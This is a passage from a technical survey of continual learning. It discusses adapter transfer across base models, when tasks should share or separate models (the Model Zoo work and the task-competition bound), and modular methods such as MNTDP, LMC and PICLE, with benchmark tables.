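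ReLoRA reduces this by starting from a weighted mixture of the old adapter and the change in the base model, then training further. It reached the required quality up to 8.9 times faster than the methods it was compared with. Even at that best-case speed, updating 10,000 adapters once would cost about $17,000. The weights strongly affect accuracy. On one news-classification dataset, adding both parts at full strength gave 35.6% accuracy, while tuned weights gave 77.2%.

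### GRAFT and transfer between base models

GRAFT tries to make old adapters useful on a different but related base. Dinh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAFT*, start with adapters for Qwen2.5-7B, a language model, and use them on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a version that also handles images. An adapter's A matrix reads the signals inside its base model, and further training on images has changed those signals. GRAFT therefore runs the same text through both models and finds a matrix T that turns the new model's signals into approximations of the old ones:

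(signals in the new model) · T ≈ (signals in the old model)

It puts T in front of the old adapter and trains the adapter's two matrices on the new task, keeping T fixed. It then multiplies T into A, so the result is an ordinary adapter that runs without the old model. The same T works for every adapter moved between these two models, and fitting T took only 461 short texts.

The method requires both models to divide text into the same tokens and have matching layers, and it needs labelled training data for each task. Qwen2.5-VL meets the first two conditions because its developers built it from Qwen2.5, but a model from another family, such as Llama, normally would not.

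Dinh and colleagues tested GRAFT on ten language tasks, and for each task they chose the most relevant adapter from a library that began with 28 public ones. They compared GRAFT with new adapters trained from random weights on the same data for the same number of steps. Average accuracy was 83.3% with GRAFT and 82.2% with the new adapters. The gain of 1.17 points was statistically significant, but the gain on one task was 4.6 points, and the average gain on the other nine was 0.8.

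The old adapters were useful even without T. Dinh and colleagues tested this in only one task order, where new adapters averaged about 82.0%, old adapters copied directly and then trained reached 83.0%, and GRAFT reached 83.7%. Most of the gain came from starting with a related adapter, and they didn't test whether the remaining 0.66 points could be due to chance. GRAFT also gained 2.13 points on five image tasks, but those adapters came from the same base model and needed no transfer.

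The experiment also doesn't measure how much of an old adapter's skill survives the move. Each adapter trained on labelled data for a new task, so GRAFT gives retraining a slightly better start but doesn't remove the need for it. Copied weights helped here and not in Heirloom because GRAFT compared them with a random start, whereas Heirloom compared them with an adapter that had already learned film tagging on the new base.

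Other methods aim to transfer adapters without any training. *LoRA-X* (2025) does this between related image generators, but only for adapters trained in a special form. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) aligns the weights of different language models without using any data. If such methods became reliable for ordinary adapters, they would remove most of the work of changing base models.

### When cost decides the matter

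For a company with 20 adapters, these costs are unlikely to matter. The adapters fit on one GPU, and retraining them all for a new base model, at four GPU-hours each, would cost about $300. Even 10,000 adapters can be cheap if the base model stays the same, the facts they contain rarely change and most requests go to a few of them.

Resource demands become decisive when memory is tight, as on a phone, when users need quick answers from thousands of rarely used adapters, or when the base model changes often. In that last case, an operator can keep the old base available and move each adapter to the new one only when someone next needs it, which avoids moving adapters that nobody uses. The operator must then run two base models for a while, and can move an adapter only if its training data, or at least suitable inputs for the old model to label, still exist. A company that deletes its training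 data to save a few dollars a month may therefore be unable to move its library.

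## Separate models when tasks overlap

Even a library that needs little storage and compute and has a perfect router can be less accurate than one shared model, because each stored model learns only from its own task's data and has to relearn whatever the tasks have in common. Separate models do better when tasks conflict, because a shared model then has to trade accuracy on one task for accuracy on another.

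Both effects appear in a model that learns a single number. Suppose a factory makes two products and wants to predict how long a drill bit lasts on each. The true averages are 100 and 104 hours, and individual bits vary around them with a standard deviation of 10 hours. With m worn-out bits per product, a standard deviation of s and a difference of d between the true averages, the expected squared errors are

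separate averages: s² / m

one pooled average: d² / 4 + s² / (2m)

Pooling halves the error due to chance but adds an error because the products differ.

| Bits per product | Separate averages | Pooled average | Best mixture of the two products' averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 16.5 | 15.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 4.5 | 0.94 |

Pooling is more accurate than keeping separate averages with four bits per product, but less accurate with 100. The two methods are equally accurate at 2s²/d², or 12.5 bits per product. A weighted mixture of the two products' averages is more accurate than either method. For each product, the best mixture gives the other product's average a weight of 38% with four bits and 6% with 100. But to choose that weight, the factory has to know how different the products are.

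Tasks can share much more than a similar average. In *Model Zoo*, Ramesh and Chaudhari (2021) analyse tasks whose inputs are simple transformations of each other, like the rotated digits on which one shared network clearly beat 20 separate ones. The number of examples needed to train a separate model for one task grows with D, the largest number of inputs that models of that design can label in every possible way. When tasks that differ only by a transformation are learned together, the number needed per task can instead depend on the logarithm of the number of possible transformations. For 20 rotations, the figure that replaces D is at most 2 · log 20, or about 6, while D is usually in the thousands or more. However, the proof requires roughly 9,000 tasks if D is 1,000, so although it explains why sharing helps, it can't predict the gain from 20 tasks.

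Task competition is a different problem from forgetting. It occurs when training one model on several tasks makes it worse at one of them than training on that task alone would. In the earlier example, the two-weight model forgot task A when it was trained on task B, although the weights (3, −1) solve both. Suppose instead that a new task has the same input as task A, (1, 1), but a target of 4 instead of 2. No weights can solve both tasks, and joint training settles on an output of 3, which is wrong for both. Replay can't fix this, because even perfect replay only reproduces joint training, but two separate models would get both tasks right.

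### The task-competition theorem

Real tasks rarely contradict each other so directly, and a network can give each one its own output layer. They still compete for the layers they share. Ramesh and Chaudhari derive a bound on how well a task can do when it trains with others. They measure a model h by its excess error on task i, which is

Eᵢ(h) = error rate of h on task i − lowest error rate on task i of any model of the same design

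Let hᵢ* be the model with that lowest error rate. Task i is related to task j with exponent ρ, which is at least 1, if every possible model h satisfies

(error rate of h on task j) − (error rate of hᵢ* on task j) ≤ c · Eᵢ(h)^(1/ρ)

where c is a constant. A model that is nearly the best at task i is then not much worse at task j than hᵢ* is. If c is 1 and the excess error on task i is 0.01, the gap on task j is at most 0.01 for ρ = 1 but can be 0.1 for ρ = 2. Examples of task i are therefore less useful for learning task j when ρ is larger. Even with ρ = 1, hᵢ* itself may be bad at task j.

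Now suppose one model trains on k tasks with m examples each. Task 1 is the one of interest, and the others join in order of their exponents towards it, smallest first. With probability at least 1 − δ, the trained model h satisfies

E₁(h) ≤ (1/k) · Σ E₁(hᵢ*) + c · [ê + c′ · √((D − log δ) / (km))]^(1/ρ_max)

Here ê is the average training error, c′ is another constant, and ρ_max is the largest exponent in the group. The published statement also divides the second term by k, but the published proof doesn't support that factor.

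The first term measures the harm from less relevant data. It averages how badly the best model for each task in the group does on task 1, and it is zero if the model is trained on task 1 alone. The second term reflects the benefit of more shared data, since km grows with every task added to the group. A distant task can cancel some of this benefit by raising ρ_max.

In an invented example, both constants and all the exponents are 1, there is no training error, and (D − log δ)/m is 0.01. The best models for three other tasks have excess errors of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.20 on task 1.

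| Tasks trained together | Cost of less relevant data | Error from limited data | Bound on excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.071 | 0.081 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
| 4 | 0.065 | 0.050 | 0.115 |

The bound is lowest when task 1 trains with the two nearest tasks. The best group for another task might be different. A larger network can reduce the first term because it can fit more varied tasks at once, but it has a larger D, so it needs more data.

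The theorem describes the trade-off but doesn't give a practical way to calculate it. Nobody knows the constants for a real network, and Ramesh and Chaudhari say that estimating the exponents is about as hard as training on all the tasks. They also expect the first term to grow as tasks are added, but ordering tasks by their exponents doesn't guarantee this, because the best model for a task with a small exponent can still do badly on task 1.

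One test for competition between tasks used CIFAR-100, with its 100 classes divided into 20 tasks of related classes, such as people or aquatic mammals. In most pairs, the tasks helped each other. However, accuracy on food containers was highest when that task was trained alone, and training with aquatic mammals lowered accuracy on most other tasks. The effects of training larger groups together were harder to predict. Accuracy on large man-made outdoor things was good with 11 tasks, dropped sharply when a twelfth was added, and improved again with the fourteenth. Each result comes from a separately trained network, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

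### How Model Zoo works

Testing every possible group of tasks would take far too long. Model Zoo, the method that Ramesh and Chaudhari propose, uses its own errors as a cheap guide. When a new task arrives, the system gives each past task i a weight

weight of task i ∝ exp(average of −log p over the task's training examples)

where p is the probability that the existing models give to the right answer. This is the same as one divided by the geometric mean of p, so a task on which that mean is 0.45 gets twice the weight of one on which it is 0.9. The system draws up to four past tasks at random according to these weights. It then trains a new small network on them and the new task together, with shared layers and a separate output layer for each task, and never changes that network again.

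To answer a question about a task, the system averages the probabilities from every network that trained on it. If a task first arrives at stage 3 and the system draws it again at stages 7 and 12, three networks contribute. Over 20 stages, the networks have 90 places for tasks in total, so an average of 4.5 networks train on each task. Answering therefore takes about five times as long as with one network.

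Model Zoo can improve its answers to old tasks, unlike the frozen designs described earlier. Its stored networks don't change either, but new ones can join the average for an old task. Adding networks can also lower accuracy, and accuracy on food containers did fall at later stages.

The new network doesn't reuse the old networks' weights. It benefits from earlier tasks only by training on their data again, so from the fifth stage onwards each new task requires about five tasks' worth of training. Model Zoo can therefore improve accuracy on later tasks, but it doesn't reduce the training they require.

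Weighting the choice of past tasks made little difference. On the 20 tasks of related classes, Model Zoo scored 84.27% with weighting and 83.60% when it drew past tasks with equal probability. This may be because the networks fit their training data almost perfectly, which makes the weights nearly equal. Most of the gain evidently comes from training on several tasks and averaging, not from choosing the right tasks.

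### Isolated models, Model Zoo and joint training

Ramesh and Chaudhari compared Model Zoo with isolated networks, one for each task, and with a single network trained jointly on all tasks. The table gives average percentage accuracy for sequences of 20 tasks. Coarse-CIFAR100 groups related classes into each task. Split-CIFAR100 divides the same images by label order, so the classes within a task are less alike, which makes most tasks easier.

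| | Isolated | Model Zoo | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-miniImageNet | 86.28 | 96.84 | 90.83 |
| Coarse-CIFAR100 | 80.72 | 84.27 | 83.19 |
| Split-CIFAR100 | 91.90 | 94.99 | 95.38 |
| Coarse-CIFAR100, a fifth of the data | 65.34 | 66.80 | 69.05 |
| Split-CIFAR100, a fifth of the data | 80.04 | 86.27 | 87.93 |

Joint training beat isolated networks in every row, so on average, training on these tasks together helps more than it hurts. As with the drill bits, sharing matters more when data are scarce. On Split-CIFAR100, joint training led isolated networks by 3.5 points when both used all the data and by 7.9 points when both used a fifth of it. On Coarse-CIFAR100, the lead grew from 2.5 to 3.7 points.

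Model Zoo beat joint training on Split-miniImageNet and, with all the data, on Coarse-CIFAR100. With less data, it did worse than joint training on both CIFAR-100 sequences. This roughly fits the theorem, since a network that trains on only five tasks has less competition but also less data. But the difference on Coarse-CIFAR100 with a fifth of the data is uncertain, because Model Zoo's score had a standard deviation of over six points.

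Ramesh and Chaudhari attribute Model Zoo's lead over joint training to reduced competition. But Model Zoo used 20 networks and joint training used one, and averaging several networks often raises accuracy by itself. To test the effect of averaging, they used smaller networks that made only one pass through the data at each stage. On Split-miniImageNet, a large ensemble of isolated networks scored 67.3%, hardly better than the 65.8% for single isolated networks, while Model Zoo scored 81.0%, so averaging alone can't explain the gain. Some of it may come from extra training, since each Model Zoo network trained on data from up to five tasks instead of one.

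A larger network trained jointly would have been a fairer comparison, because the theorem implies that it should suffer less from competition between tasks. The experiments don't include one, so they show that several small networks can beat one small network, but not that separate networks beat a shared network of the same total size.

Model Zoo's best results also depend on keeping all the old data. On Split-miniImageNet, a version with small networks scored 94.3% when it replayed all the old data but only 84.6% when it replayed a tenth of it, close to the 82.5% for isolated networks of the same size. Replaying a tenth of the data did slightly worse than isolated networks on Split-CIFAR100, but beat full replay by 3.5 points on Coarse-CIFAR100. That last result makes little sense, and suggests that differences of this size don't mean much.

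All these results assume a known task identity, because Model Zoo has no router to choose which networks to average.

### The isolated baseline

The isolated networks beat most of the continual learning methods of the time. On Split-CIFAR100 they scored 91.9%, compared with 42.4% for elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and 59.2% for progressive networks. But the comparison is unfair, because those two methods and many others made only one training pass through each task, while the isolated networks made 200.

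Ramesh and Chaudhari also compared methods after a single pass through the training data. "Small" networks have 120,000 weights, and "larger" networks have about 30 times as many. TAG, which uses gradients from earlier tasks to adjust the size of training steps, was the best earlier method in this comparison. Accuracy is in per cent.

| One pass per task | Coarse-CIFAR100 | Split-miniImageNet |
|---|---|---|
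| Ordinary sequential training | 34.5 | 46.7 |
| EWC | 34.7 | 47.9 |
| TAG | 43.3 | 58.4 |
| Isolated, larger networks | 41.3 | 40.2 |
| Isolated, small networks | 58.7 | 65.8 |
| Model Zoo, small networks | 60.3 | 81.0 |

Small isolated networks still clearly outperformed the earlier methods, but larger ones did not, because one pass through the data was too little to train them. The 50-point lead over EWC on Split-CIFAR100 therefore comes mostly from a difference in training time. With equal training time, there is still a lead of 7 to 15 points over the best competitor. This agrees with van de Ven and colleagues' results for small separate networks.

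A continual learning method should have to beat isolated models, not just an unprotected network. On Coarse-CIFAR100, EWC's accuracy on each task just after learning it was 52.2%, and it then lost much of that. Small isolated networks reached 58.7%, so EWC would have trailed them even if it had forgotten nothing.

### How forgetting depends on task similarity

If sharing helps similar tasks, one might expect a single network to forget least when its tasks are most alike. But in Evron and colleagues' linear model, forgetting after a single pass is worst when the inputs are at 45 degrees. For two compatible tasks with one example each, the error on the old task just after training on the new one is proportional to

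sin θ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between their inputs. The sine reflects how much of the new task the model still has to learn, and the cosine how much of the resulting change affects the old task. The product is 0.17 at 10 degrees, 0.5 at 45 degrees and 0.17 again at 80 degrees. Nearly identical tasks require little change, and nearly unrelated ones are barely affected by it.

*Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) describes a similar pattern in deep networks that classify images, with forgetting worst when the tasks are of intermediate similarity. This pattern would explain two experimental results that first seemed contradictory. In one setting, a network forgot less when the second task was similar to the first, while in another it forgot less when the tasks were dissimilar. The paper derives a mathematical model with a peak at intermediate similarity and confirms it in experiments.

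How similar two tasks are depends on the features a network has learned as well as on the images. Two tasks can look alike to a person but use quite different features, or look different but use similar ones, so task names are a poor guide to how much the tasks will interfere.

Theoretical work from 2021 found the same peak in a teacher-student model, in which one network learns to reproduce the outputs of a different fixed network for each task. Researchers can set the similarity of the tasks exactly by choosing the fixed networks. In *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Graham (2023) looked for an effect of similarity in a much simpler learner, which stored its estimate of the value of each move in a table. The learner had to move between connected points to reach a goal in as few steps as possible. After training it on a new task, Graham retested it on the old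 one.

In about a hundred trials, forgetting varied a lot, and task similarity had no statistically significant effect by itself. This is at most weak evidence against a peak, because the trials covered the range of similarities unevenly. There is also reason to expect a table to behave differently from a neural network, because changing one entry leaves the others unchanged. Two tasks therefore interfere only where they need different values in the same entry. In a neural network, training on one input also changes the answers to similar inputs.

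Tasks of intermediate similarity don't necessarily need separate models, even when they cause the most forgetting. In the two-weight model, for example, replay was enough to prevent the forgetting. Before separating two tasks, it is worth checking whether joint training can solve both.

### Factories and changing environments

Manufacturers face this choice whenever they introduce a new product. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tests continual learning on five years of maintenance data from Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. Each new configuration changes the sensor data, but earlier ones remain in production, so the model has to keep working for all of them. The machines produce too much data for Bosch to keep it all and retrain repeatedly.

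The study combined continual learning with robust optimisation, which chooses maintenance decisions that still work reasonably well if the predictions are somewhat wrong. This gave better predictions and lower maintenance costs than every type of alternative tested, including a separate model for each configuration. Feuerriegel reports a reduction of more than 40% in cost-related indicators relative to a broad set of baselines, which also includes fine-tuning, online learning and methods for adapting a model to new kinds of data. The saving over separate models alone could be smaller or larger.

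The setting favours a shared model, because the task is presumably much the same for every configuration and a separate model for a new product starts with very little data. The result is still useful evidence that separate models can perform worse than a shared one in practice as well as on image benchmarks.

Results in visual inspection are more mixed. In *Does Continual Anomaly Detection Require Continual Training?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared six families of defect detectors, which learn what a normal product looks like, on two standard sets of product images. In the baseline versions, each product category had its own frozen detector, and a router chose one by comparing parts of the image with normal examples from each category. Further training improved on the frozen detectors only in some settings. A shared model could outperform the separate detectors when real images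 of earlier products were available, so the benefit of sharing depended on access to old data, as it did with Model Zoo.

Sharing across time can also do harm when the environment changes. In *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026), language model agents worked out the rules of a business system that changed three times. After each change, one agent revised its existing description of the rules and another started from scratch. The score measured the overlap between predicted and actual effects, with 100 as a perfect match. The table gives the results for each language model used.

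| | Gemma-4-31B | Qwen-3.6-27B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over three changes, from scratch | 84.7 | 74.6 | 66.1 |
| Average over three changes, revised | 89.5 | 78.1 | 75.8 |
| Last change only, from scratch | 90.2 | 81.2 | 70.7 |
| Last change only, revised | 79.9 | 74.1 | 67.8 |

Revising was better on average than starting from scratch, but worse after the last change, because the agent kept predicting the effects of a rule that no longer existed. *When Experience Helps or Hinders* (2026), a study of robot learning, also found that sharing and keeping earlier learning both had advantages while the environment was stable, but neither consistently gave the lowest added cost when it changed.

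### When to share and when to separate

Tasks should share a model when pooling their data reduces error more than the differences between the tasks increase it. Sharing is usually better when each task has few examples and the tasks have compatible answers. Separate models are usually better when each task has plenty of data or when the right answer for one task is wrong for another. Forgetting alone is not a good reason to separate tasks if the old data are available for replay.

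Similarity is hard to judge in advance, so the safest approach is to test it. An engineer can set aside some data from each task for testing, then train one model on the new task alone and another on the new task together with the most promising old ones. The tasks belong together if the new task does better in the shared model and no old task does noticeably worse than it would in a model of its own. The engineer needs to compare results for each task separately, because an average can hide a loss on one task behind a large gain on another. If the old data no longer exist, the engineer can't run this test, and separate adapters on a shared base model are a reasonable compromise.

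The better choice between pooling and separating can change as data accumulate. The drill-bit factory should pool its records until it has about a dozen worn-out bits for each product, and then use a separate average for each.

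## Building new models from stored modules

Two tasks may have enough in common to share part of a network but not all of it. A library can therefore store modules, such as single layers or small groups of layers, instead of whole models. The network for a new task then combines frozen modules from earlier tasks with new ones trained only for what is missing. This network can be of ordinary size, whereas the saved copies that Hess and colleagues tested all had to run together.

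### How MNTDP builds a model

Veniat, Denoyer and Ranzato (2020), in *Efficient Continual Learning with Modular Networks and Task-Driven Priors*, introduced a method called MNTDP. Every model it builds has the same number of layers and uses one module from the library in each. The list of modules that a task uses, from the input upwards, is the task's path. When a new task arrives, MNTDP goes through five steps:

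1. It runs the new task's images through every stored model and records the features just below the final layer.
2. It labels each image by looking at the five images with the most similar features. The stored model whose features give the highest accuracy in this test supplies the starting path.
3. It makes variants of that path. Each variant keeps the old modules up to some layer and has new, untrained modules above it.
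4. It trains each variant separately, changing only the new modules, and keeps the variant that does best on held-back data.
5. It freezes the winner's new modules, adds them to the library and discards the other variants.

These restrictions are necessary because the number of possible paths grows very quickly. With N modules to choose from in each of L layers, there are N^L paths. Veniat and colleagues used a small image network with seven modules, one per layer. After five tasks that share no modules, a sixth can choose between five old modules and a new one in each layer, which gives 6⁷ = 279,936 paths. After 99 such tasks, there are 100⁷, or a hundred trillion. The system normally has to train a path's new modules to find out how good the path is, so it can't try every path.

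MNTDP requires every module above a new module to be new too. For the sixth task, this leaves 1 + 5 + 5² + … + 5⁷ = 97,656 paths. MNTDP also takes all the old modules from the single most similar past task, which reduces the number of paths to eight. One of these is the old model unchanged, so the system trains only seven networks however large the library becomes. The similarity test in the first two steps takes longer as the library grows, but it involves no training. The test is essential, because MNTDP stopped sharing modules when Veniat and colleagues chose the past task at random.

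A model with seven modules has about 607,000 weights, 650 of them in the final layer. A task that needs only a new final layer therefore adds about 0.1% of a model's weights to the library.

### The CTrL streams

Standard benchmarks are a weak test of reuse. On ten tasks, each with ten kinds of object, MNTDP scored 83% and independent models scored 82%. They used almost the same storage because MNTDP had shared nothing between tasks. The tasks were fairly distinct, and each had enough data to train a good model by itself.

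Veniat and colleagues therefore designed CTrL (Continual Transfer Learning), a set of task sequences that they call streams. In four of the five short streams, the last task is a version of the first, with four unrelated image tasks in between. In the fifth, all the tasks are unrelated.

| Stream | First task | Last task |
|---|---|---|
| Same task, less data | Ten kinds of object, 4,000 training images | The same, 400 images |
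| Same task, more data | Ten kinds of object, 400 images | The same, 4,000 images |
| Changed inputs | Handwritten digits on a coloured background, 4,000 images | Digits on a different background colour, 50 images |
| Changed outputs | Ten kinds of object, 4,000 images | The same kinds with shuffled labels, 400 images |
| Unrelated tasks | Handwritten digits, 400 images | Ten kinds of object, 4,000 images |

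The next table gives forward transfer on the last task, in percentage points relative to an independent model. All methods received the task identity. Two simple baselines freeze the first task's network and train either a new final layer or a new first layer for each later task. The version of EWC in the table merges its penalties into one. Its penalty strength was chosen by going through the whole stream repeatedly, which MNTDP wasn't allowed to do.

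| | Independent model, % | MNTDP | New final layer | New first layer | Progressive network | EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same task, less data | 36 | +36 | +35 | +29 | +29 | +33 |
| Same task, more data | 71 | +1 | −28 | −34 | −17 | −31 |
| Changed inputs | 60 | +2 | −21 | +35 | +10 | +27 |
| Changed outputs | 37 | +33 | +33 | −12 | +25 | +29 |
| Unrelated tasks | 71 | −1 | −42 | −44 | −15 | −43 |

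In every stream, MNTDP came within two points of whichever simple option did better, an independent model or a frozen network with a new final layer. Neither option works well in every stream, and MNTDP picked the right one without any information about how the tasks were related. Progressive networks use all the old features, relevant or not, and lost 15 points on the unrelated tasks.

Averaged over all tasks in the five streams, MNTDP scored 64% and used 11.6 MB. Independent models scored 58% with 14.1 MB, progressive networks 57% with 48.2 MB, and EWC 43% with 7.3 MB. The lead over independent models is small because only the last task in each stream has anything relevant to reuse.

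CTrL also has a stream of 100 tasks, each with five classes from one of several image datasets. Some tasks have up to 5,000 training images and others only 25. The share of 25-image tasks rises from half of the tasks in the first third of the stream to all of them in the last third.

| 100 tasks | Average accuracy, % | Storage, MB | Training computation, trillions of operations |
|---|---|---|---|
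| Independent models | 57 | 244 | 3,542 |
| MNTDP | 75 | 102 | 26,067 |
| MNTDP, cheaper version | 68 | 159 | 5,438 |
| One frozen network, new final layers | 43 | 2.6 | 5,574 |
| EWC | 27 | 7.4 | 3,883 |

Another version saves computation by sampling one path at a time during training and sharing the new modules among paths, but it produces worse models.

MNTDP's results are good evidence that a library can accumulate useful parts. The method was 18 points more accurate than independent models and stored the equivalent of 42 networks for 100 tasks. But the tasks overlap heavily. In one published version of the stream, tasks 19 and 20 contain the same five handwritten digits in a different order. MNTDP also used more than seven times as much training computation as independent models, although the wait is similar because the seven candidates can train side by side on one GPU.

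### What MNTDP can't reuse

Freezing prevents old tasks from benefiting from new ones. In the stream where the last task repeats the first with more data, the library ends up with a model that scores 72% on those ten kinds of object, but the first task keeps its old path, which scores 37%. MNTDP would need some of the first task's data to check whether switching it to the newer modules would help, and it keeps none.

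MNTDP also fails to reuse useful modules when the inputs change. On the digits with a new background colour, it scored 62%, while a frozen network with a new first layer scored 95%. The old upper layers were evidently still useful, but MNTDP's search excludes networks with new modules below old ones.

Suppose a lower module adds two inputs and an upper module doubles the sum, so the output is 2(x₁ + x₂). If a new task triples the targets, only the upper module has to change. If x₁ is instead ten times too large in the new task and x₂ is unchanged, only the lower module has to change, to one that divides x₁ by ten before adding. MNTDP can find the first solution, but in the second case it has to train both modules again because it cannot put a new module below a reused one. Veniat and colleagues chose this restriction because they expected outputs to change more often than inputs. That may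 be true of many image benchmarks, but a new camera or sensor changes the inputs.

### Local module composition

MNTDP needs the task identity to look up a stored path. Ostapenko, Rodríguez and colleagues (2021), in *Continual Learning via Local Module Composition*, do without stored paths. Their method, LMC, gives each module a second small network that measures how familiar an input is. In most layers, this second network tries to reconstruct the module's input from the module's output. It trains only on inputs that the module itself trained on, so it makes small errors on similar inputs and larger ones on unfamiliar inputs. LMC adds up the outputs of all the modules in a layer, using the weights

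weight of module m = exp(−error of m) / Σ exp(−error of n), summed over all modules n in the layer

With two modules and errors of 1 and 3, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12.

LMC adds a module to a layer when the input is unusually unfamiliar to every module there, judged by the average and spread of each module's scores. It then starts a "projection phase", which trains the new module to produce outputs that are familiar to the frozen modules above it. This lets LMC put a new module below old ones, as the changed-inputs stream requires. Familiar outputs aren't necessarily correct, so the experiments also trained the new module on the task's loss during this phase.

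The table gives average accuracy over all tasks in each stream, in per cent. LMC uses task identity, when it is available, only to choose the final layer. MNTDP uses the path that gives the most confident answer when task identity is not available.

| | Independent models | MNTDP | LMC | MNTDP, no task identity | LMC, no task identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same task, less data | 62.7 | 66.3 | 66.6 | 41.9 | 67.2 |
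| Same task, more data | 63.2 | 62.6 | 60.1 | 43.2 | 62.2 |
| Changed inputs | 63.1 | 67.9 | 69.5 | 32.7 | 68.5 |
| Changed outputs | 63.1 | 65.8 | 66.7 | 37.9 | 55.1 |
| Unrelated tasks | 63.9 | 64.0 | 61.6 | 35.1 | 63.5 |

LMC loses little without task identity, except in the stream where the outputs change. There, the same images have different labels in the first and last tasks, so the image alone can't determine the right answer. LMC's results also had standard deviations of up to five points across runs, so most of its differences from MNTDP with task identity are uncertain.

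When LMC was not given task identity, it could also get around the first of MNTDP's limits. When the last task repeated the first with more data, LMC sent images from the first task to the newer, better-trained modules. Backward transfer was +2.3 points, although every old module stayed frozen. The gain is small and uncertain, but it shows that a library can improve on an old task by changing which modules handle it.

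Ostapenko and colleagues also tested whether modules work in new combinations. They trained on five pairs of handwritten digits, each in a single combination of colours, then tested all 25 combinations of digits and colours. LMC did much better on the unseen combinations than MNTDP or EWC, but it did badly without the projection phase. In another test, they combined two separately trained libraries layer by layer, without further training. One had learned coloured digits mostly on red backgrounds and the other mostly on green, and the combined library used different modules for each background colour.

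Choosing modules by familiarity gets harder as the library grows. On the 100-task stream, LMC scored 63.9% with 32 modules but only about 61% with 98. MNTDP scored 68.9% with 142 modules, though it had the advantage of using the task identity to choose every module. LMC's small library isn't a sign of efficient reuse, because a larger one would have made it worse at choosing modules.

### Searching in both directions

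Valkov, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Modular Continual Learning*, return to choosing one module per layer, with the task identity known. Their method, PICLE, estimates how promising a path is before training it and searches separately for lower and upper modules to reuse.

For the lower layers, PICLE stores a compressed mean and covariance of the inputs that each module received in training. This is similar to ContLoRA's router, except that each module has its own summary. Starting at the bottom layer, PICLE selects the module whose summary best matches the new task's inputs to that layer, with some preference for modules that were accurate on their original task. It then trains a network with new modules above this one, moves up a layer and repeats. With L layers, it trains L networks. The reused modules can come from different past tasks, which MNTDP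 doesn't allow.

This doesn't work for the upper layers, because the signals that reach them depend on lower modules that don't exist yet. PICLE compares groups of upper modules by their outputs on a shared set of stored signals. If two groups compute similar functions, they should work about equally well on the new task. PICLE trains networks with a few of the groups and uses a Gaussian process, a standard method for predicting unknown values from similar known ones, to decide which group to try next. Once it has found the best past task, it tests how many of that task's upper modules to keep. The number of trials is fixed, so the amount of training doesn't grow with the library.

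Valkov and colleagues also ran MNTDP and LMC on the CTrL streams. The table gives forward transfer on the last task, in percentage points.

| | MNTDP | LMC | PICLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task, less data | +20.7 | +18.4 | +20.7 |
| Same task, more data | 0.0 | −3.0 | 0.0 |
| Changed inputs | −0.6 | +17.4 | +16.3 |
| Changed outputs | +17.1 | +16.8 | +17.1 |
| Unrelated tasks | 0.0 | −10.8 | 0.0 |

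PICLE gained about as much as LMC when the inputs changed and, unlike LMC, lost nothing on unrelated tasks. On the 100-task stream, PICLE averaged 69.7%, compared with 65.6% for MNTDP, 64.5% for LMC and 55.0% for independent models. The three papers report different scores for MNTDP on this stream (75%, 68.9% and 65.6%), so only scores from the same paper are comparable.

A harder set of streams tests whether modules from two tasks can work together. Each task asks a yes-or-no question about a pair of images, such as whether both show a number below 5. In one stream, the last task combines the kind of image from one earlier task with the kind of question from another, and has only a few examples. PICLE beat an independent model by 46 points, and MNTDP beat it by 11. MNTDP found the right modules for the images but couldn't connect them to the other task's modules for the question. A few examples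 can be enough to choose between existing modules even when they are far too few to train new ones.

None of the modular methods in this comparison improved performance on old tasks. Valkov and colleagues attribute this to freezing, but LMC's small gain without task identity suggests that the fixed assignment of modules to tasks also contributes.

### Modules in large pretrained models

All of these experiments trained small networks from scratch. A large pretrained model already supplies most of the general features, so stored modules have less to add.

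*Self-Expansion of Pre-trained Models with Mixture of Adapters for Continual Learning* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) applies an approach like LMC's to adapters on a frozen vision transformer. The system, SEMA, adds an adapter to a layer only if the new images are unlike those any existing adapter there was trained on. A small router then blends the adapters' outputs. When the researchers trained SEMA on five varied tasks and allowed new adapters only in the last layer, it added one for each of the first three tasks and reused them for the last two.

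Allowing new adapters in the last three layers gave a final accuracy of 89.6% on that set, compared with 83.7% for a version that kept only the first task's adapters. On a set of difficult photographs, the figures were 53.3% and 49.9%. However, picking a single adapter at random in each layer scored 88.5% and 50.4% on the two sets, almost the same as picking the adapter with the highest weight (88.6% and 50.6%). Since adding adapters helped but how they were chosen made little difference, this is weak evidence that individual adapters hold distinct reusable skills.

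Reuse looks even less useful with publicly shared adapters. In *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, Liu, Je and colleagues (2026) collected 958 LoRA adapters for a Llama model with eight billion weights and tested them on 62 tasks, each with 100 labelled examples. They first added one adapter at a time and tuned its strength in each part of the model. Several adapters improved on the base model, but few did meaningfully better than a new adapter trained on the same 100 examples.

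Blending many public adapters with the new one didn't give consistent gains either. Adapters filled with random numbers worked about as well, so any gain probably came from a general steadying effect on training rather than from knowledge in the adapters. Knowledge did transfer when the researchers deliberately trained adapters on highly relevant tasks. *Position* (2025), which calls for a pause in work on recycling adapters, similarly finds that combining them doesn't help with a new task unless their training data already covered it. GRAFT's modest gain from adapters matched to each task fits this pattern.

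MNTDP gained much more on its 100-task stream. It had no pretrained base, so for a new task with 25 images it had to learn almost from scratch unless it could reuse a module. The stream also contained many closely related tasks, whereas a public collection may contain nothing relevant to a particular task.

### When good modules don't fit together

A module that works perfectly by itself can still fail when combined with another. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tested this with soft prompts, which are short blocks of learned numbers placed before the input of a frozen language model. Each soft prompt taught the model one operation on a string of digits or a simple record. One digit skill moves the first digit to the end, so 26647378 becomes 66473782. Another swaps the two digits in each successive pair, so 66473782 becomes 66747328.

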